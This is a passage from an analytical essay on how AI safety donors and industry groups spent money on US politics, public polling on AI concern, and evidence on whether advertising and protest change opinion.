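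*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had put $48 million into Democratic and Republican races by mid-October. Leading the Future had spent $34.8 million, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The first includes personal donations, while the second leaves out other industry donors and Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm.

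| Safety-side funder or group | Known money |
|---|---|
| Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), and related super PACs | $20 million from Anthropic, plus at least $5.5 million that undisclosed donors supplied for the super PACs |
| Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) | $11.7 million raised, with backing from technology workers |
| Individual donors | Staff of OpenAI and Redwood Research, and the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff |

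Anthropic gave its $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections. Molly White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* nonetheless describes a super PAC in the Public First network as backed by Anthropic. That super PAC spent about $3.5 million supporting Bores. Both accounts can be true if other donors paid for the election work, but a gift that covers a group's other costs frees the rest of its budget for campaigns.

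White treats the contest mostly as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic over rules that would help one or the other. This is a fair suspicion about Anthropic's money, but it does not explain the individual donors. Eliosoff, for example, told Curi that he started giving after he saw how much the industry-funded Leading the Future was raising, because he feared that politicians would be too frightened to speak.

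Curi and White do not name FLI or Tallinn among the donors. FLI is a 501(c)(3), so it is barred from taking part in election campaigns. Tallinn, an Estonian, could probably not contribute either, because US law bars foreign citizens from giving to candidates or super PACs unless they are permanent residents. Future of Life Action and Research, a related organisation of FLI whose name suggests a lobbying arm, seems to have done little by the end of 2025, when it owed FLI only $2,883.

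The Midas Project, a very small group, has achieved the most traceable result in this contest of any group with Tallinn's support. In 2026 its Tyler Johnston traced a news site with no named editors to consultants connected with Leading the Future. The site had published 94 articles, many apparently machine-written, and had sent interview requests under the names of nonexistent reporters. The Midas Project later linked Build American AI to fake social media accounts, including one that posed as an extreme opponent of AI. Build American AI answered that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. The Midas Project was the first to publish these findings, so the credit is clear, but it is much less clear that SFF's small 2024 grant paid for any of the work.

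### Did donors create the public's distrust?

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI is manufactured. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt (Fortune, 2025). She traces much of their money to a few donors, among them Tallinn, Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin, and says they have given more than $1 billion to studying or reducing existential risk. Much of that paid for research that the public never sees. Sacks's claim can be tested, because if it is true, distrust should rise when and where the donors campaign.

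The best polling series for judging whether the campaigns changed public opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Since 2021, before the campaigns began, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | What had happened since the survey before |
|---|---|---|
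| November 2021 | 37% | — |
| December 2022 | 38% | OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks earlier |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | Millions began using ChatGPT; FLI published its pause letter |
| August 2024 | 51% | FLI campaigned for California's SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 50% | FLI's media spending rose sharply |

Nearly all of the increase came in the first half of 2023. Excluding its payment to Lightcone, FLI spent about $10 million that year, mostly on things other than publicity. The pause letter cost little and was widely covered in the news, so it may have contributed to the rise. The poll results cannot show how much of the rise was due to the letter rather than to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the warnings that leading scientists and company heads issued that spring. Over the next two years, FLI's outreach budget grew, but the figure stayed within the normal margin of error for a poll. If spending had been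 driving opinion, more of the increase should have come in those two years.

Opinion then worsened again. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good, up from 44% a year before. FLI had started its "Protect What's Human" advertisements in five states in February 2026. Those states have about 9% of the US population, so the advertisements could not have produced the full 11-point rise even if they had changed every mind there. FLI also pays for online videos and other material that crosses state borders, but data centres, fears about jobs and the chatbots themselves reach far more people.

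Different pollsters have also found this worry, so it does not depend on one pollster's methods. AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. Our World in Data (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive answers in each. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

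That last figure is the closest to FLI's message, but it is easy to overrate. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction when a pollster raises it and never think of it otherwise. Wanting slower development is also a much weaker position than wanting a ban on superintelligence. None of these polls can rule out that the campaigns had a small effect on public opinion, or a larger one on politicians and journalists, but they are strong evidence against Sacks's claim that the donors created the distrust.

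### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute, which SFF funds, uses its own polls to argue for regulation. In 2023 it announced that 72% of American voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. AP-NORC, which has no comparable stake in the answer, asked a different question and reported similar figures in 2026, 64% and 8%. The institute's result was sound on the general direction of opinion.

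Its polls on particular bills deserve more caution. In July 2024 it asked Californians about SB 1047, a bill that FLI supported with a full-page advertisement. The question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Of those polled, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

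The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, ran its own poll. It told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars and that companies might leave California. In this poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

Support minus opposition was +39 points in the institute's poll and −18 in the chamber's. The 57-point gap is about four times the rise in concern that Pew recorded between 2021 and 2023. The chamber's wording was more slanted, since the bill was aimed at developers of very expensive models, not small start-ups. But the institute's question contained no argument against the bill. Both results are best read as tests of a message, because voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides.

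### Experiments on messages and protest

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a message changes people's views, because researchers decide at random who sees it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about problems such as bias. All groups remained much more worried about the immediate harms.

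The result counters an old complaint about FLI, that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. It also gives FLI a practical reason to put children and jobs in its advertisements. But the participants answered soon after reading a few headlines in a survey, with little else to look at. Television viewers can stop watching, and they also see advertisements from the other side.

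Research on ordinary political advertising suggests how large the effects might be. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly during the 2016 presidential race. On average, an advertisement improved the rating of the candidate it favoured by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. Superintelligence is less familiar than Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump was in 2016, so opinions about it may be easier to change, but they may also revert more easily.

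How long an effect lasts matters even more to a campaign that advertised in February for laws that might pass much later. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues worked with a Texas governor's re-election campaign. They randomized when and how heavily about $2 million of television advertising ran across local markets, and interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect faded almost completely within a week or two.

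With up to $8 million to spend, FLI could have afforded to test its own advertisements in the same way, by starting them at random times in different cities. It has published polls on its principles but no experiment of this kind on "Protect What's Human".

Researchers can't assign protests at random, so they look for chance events that affect them. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places. Among counties with the same chance of rain, whether it rained that day should be unrelated to local politics, so any later difference between wet and dry counties probably came from the size of the rally.

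Counties where the weather was dry on the day of the rally gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 congressional elections, about eighteen months later, and their representatives voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. The effect lasted much longer than any found for advertising, plausibly because good weather led to a stronger local organisation that kept working after the rally.

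The Tea Party evidence is hard to apply to PauseAI. The Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, and the movement was aligned with an existing political party ahead of elections. PauseAI's largest march drew about 300 people. Michael Dickens, who donates to PauseAI US, reviewed the research on protest in 2025 and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help. But he found good evidence only for nationwide protests, and he acknowledged that the pause protests had not yet had a large visible effect.

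### The EU AI Act

The law FLI most clearly claims some credit for is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. In the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders call the Act a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". According to the Bundestag lobby register's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), FLI told the German parliament that it wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4, which companies can adapt to many uses.

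The final Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no such rules. It sorted AI systems by what people used them for, such as hiring or policing, and a model with no particular use did not fit these categories.

The timing supports FLI's claim up to a point. FLI was already working on the issue in 2021, when it gave The Future Society $120,000 for advocacy on the Act. Member states began to discuss general-purpose AI that autumn. Their governments agreed on a common position covering such systems in December 2022, but they had negotiated the text before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation.

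But FLI was one of many organisations that wanted this. European companies that build products on other firms' models had a commercial reason to put legal duties on the developers, since otherwise the duties would fall on them. ChatGPT then made the question urgent in the European Parliament, which adopted stricter rules in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with self-regulation. They did not fully succeed, and parliamentary negotiators who had public positions to defend did much to shape the compromise.

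FLI probably helped to put general-purpose models on the agenda early, when few others were paying attention and a small amount of money could have a large effect. Its influence on the final text is much harder to establish. Stronger evidence would be a draft clause that matched FLI's wording and nobody else's, or a negotiator who said they had changed position because of FLI. The annual report makes only a general claim, and the EU does not require FLI to disclose what it spent.

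### The November 2026 midterms

Two days after the congressional elections, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, declared victory in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). He said that Americans in strongly Republican and strongly Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and had rebuked those who took Silicon Valley money and "failed to demonstrate their pro-human credentials". He named no candidates and gave no figures.

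Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance had set a stricter test before the vote. She told Curi the question was whether candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation would lose, and whether people would understand the money as a central reason. In the statement, Kleinman addressed the first part in general terms and assumed the second.

Several other things could explain the pattern he describes. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Thomas herself put Republican leaders and the Trump administration on the unpopular side of the AI question, so a Democrat who wanted regulation could win for reasons unrelated to AI. Candidates whom voters linked to the industry were also hurt by local anger about data centres, which is mostly about electricity, water and land. Donors on both sides also choose whom to support. Leading the Future backed more than 40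 candidates, many of them sitting members of Congress who would probably have won anyway, so a high success rate would not show that its money worked. The same is true of the safety side's winners.

White thinks industry spending can backfire once voters know about it, and describes two candidates in the Illinois primaries, Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford, who publicly attacked the cryptocurrency industry for spending millions against them and then won. The claim is plausible, but two winners chosen after the results were known are weak evidence for it.

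The politics seem to have shifted before anyone voted. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The network spent less than its opponents had feared. Curi links the network's trouble to opposition to data centres and to warnings of catastrophe from inside the industry. FLI has helped to spread such warnings, and in September it gave a former Anthropic researcher a platform. But the current and former employees who issue the warnings would have had an audience without FLI.

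A better test would compare the results of candidates who took a clear position on AI with the results expected from their district and the national swing. The five states where FLI advertised could also be compared with similar states where it did not, but that comparison would be weak. All five had Senate races with many other issues, and Leading the Future was spending in some of the same places, including $676,000 in support of the Kentucky congressman Andy Barr.

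### Estimates of cost-effectiveness

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compares video makers by minutes watched per dollar. It adjusts the minutes for the kind of people who watch, how faithfully the video conveys its message and how well the message fits what Abramovitch and Chen think people should know about AI safety. The ranking depends heavily on these three weights, which are judgements. It also depends on the assumption that attention eventually leads to something useful, which view counts cannot test. Chen founded the crowdfunding site Manifund, so he has an interest in the field's success.

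Dickens's calculations favour campaigns in which people write to their legislators, and he thinks these may be the most important thing PauseAI US does. The calculations depend on the assumption that letters change votes that would otherwise go the wrong way. In May 2025 PauseAI US organised letters against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin was too wide for any single group's letters to have decided the vote, though letters could have mattered earlier, while senators were making up their minds.

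The experiments allow a rough estimate of what FLI's advertising costs per person persuaded. FLI planned to spend $1.2 million in North Carolina, which has about 8.7 million adults. If the advertisements reached half of them and moved opinion by 0.7 percentage points, about 30,000 people would change their minds, at a cost of $40 each. If nine tenths of them had drifted back by the time a legislature voted, the cost would be $400 for each person still persuaded. Both estimates assume that an effect measured for presidential candidates carries over to AI, and the true effect could easily be zero or several times larger.

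The Tea Party research gives an upper limit for the effect of protest on votes. Even if every PauseAI marcher produced ten votes, a march of 300 would produce 3,000 votes spread over many constituencies, which would rarely decide an election. Funding small protests therefore has to be justified by less direct benefits, such as news coverage or training organisers for a larger movement later, and there are no reliable estimates of these.

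Donors who worry about extinction usually judge a campaign instead by the expected number of lives it saves. If a $10 million campaign lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,200 of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, on average. That is about $1,200 per life, which is cheaper than the best health charities. If the reduction is one in a hundred million, each life costs about $120,000 and the campaign looks like a poor use of money. No poll or election result is precise enough to tell these two cases apart. A campaign could also raise the risk if it provokes the kind of backlash that Buterin fears.
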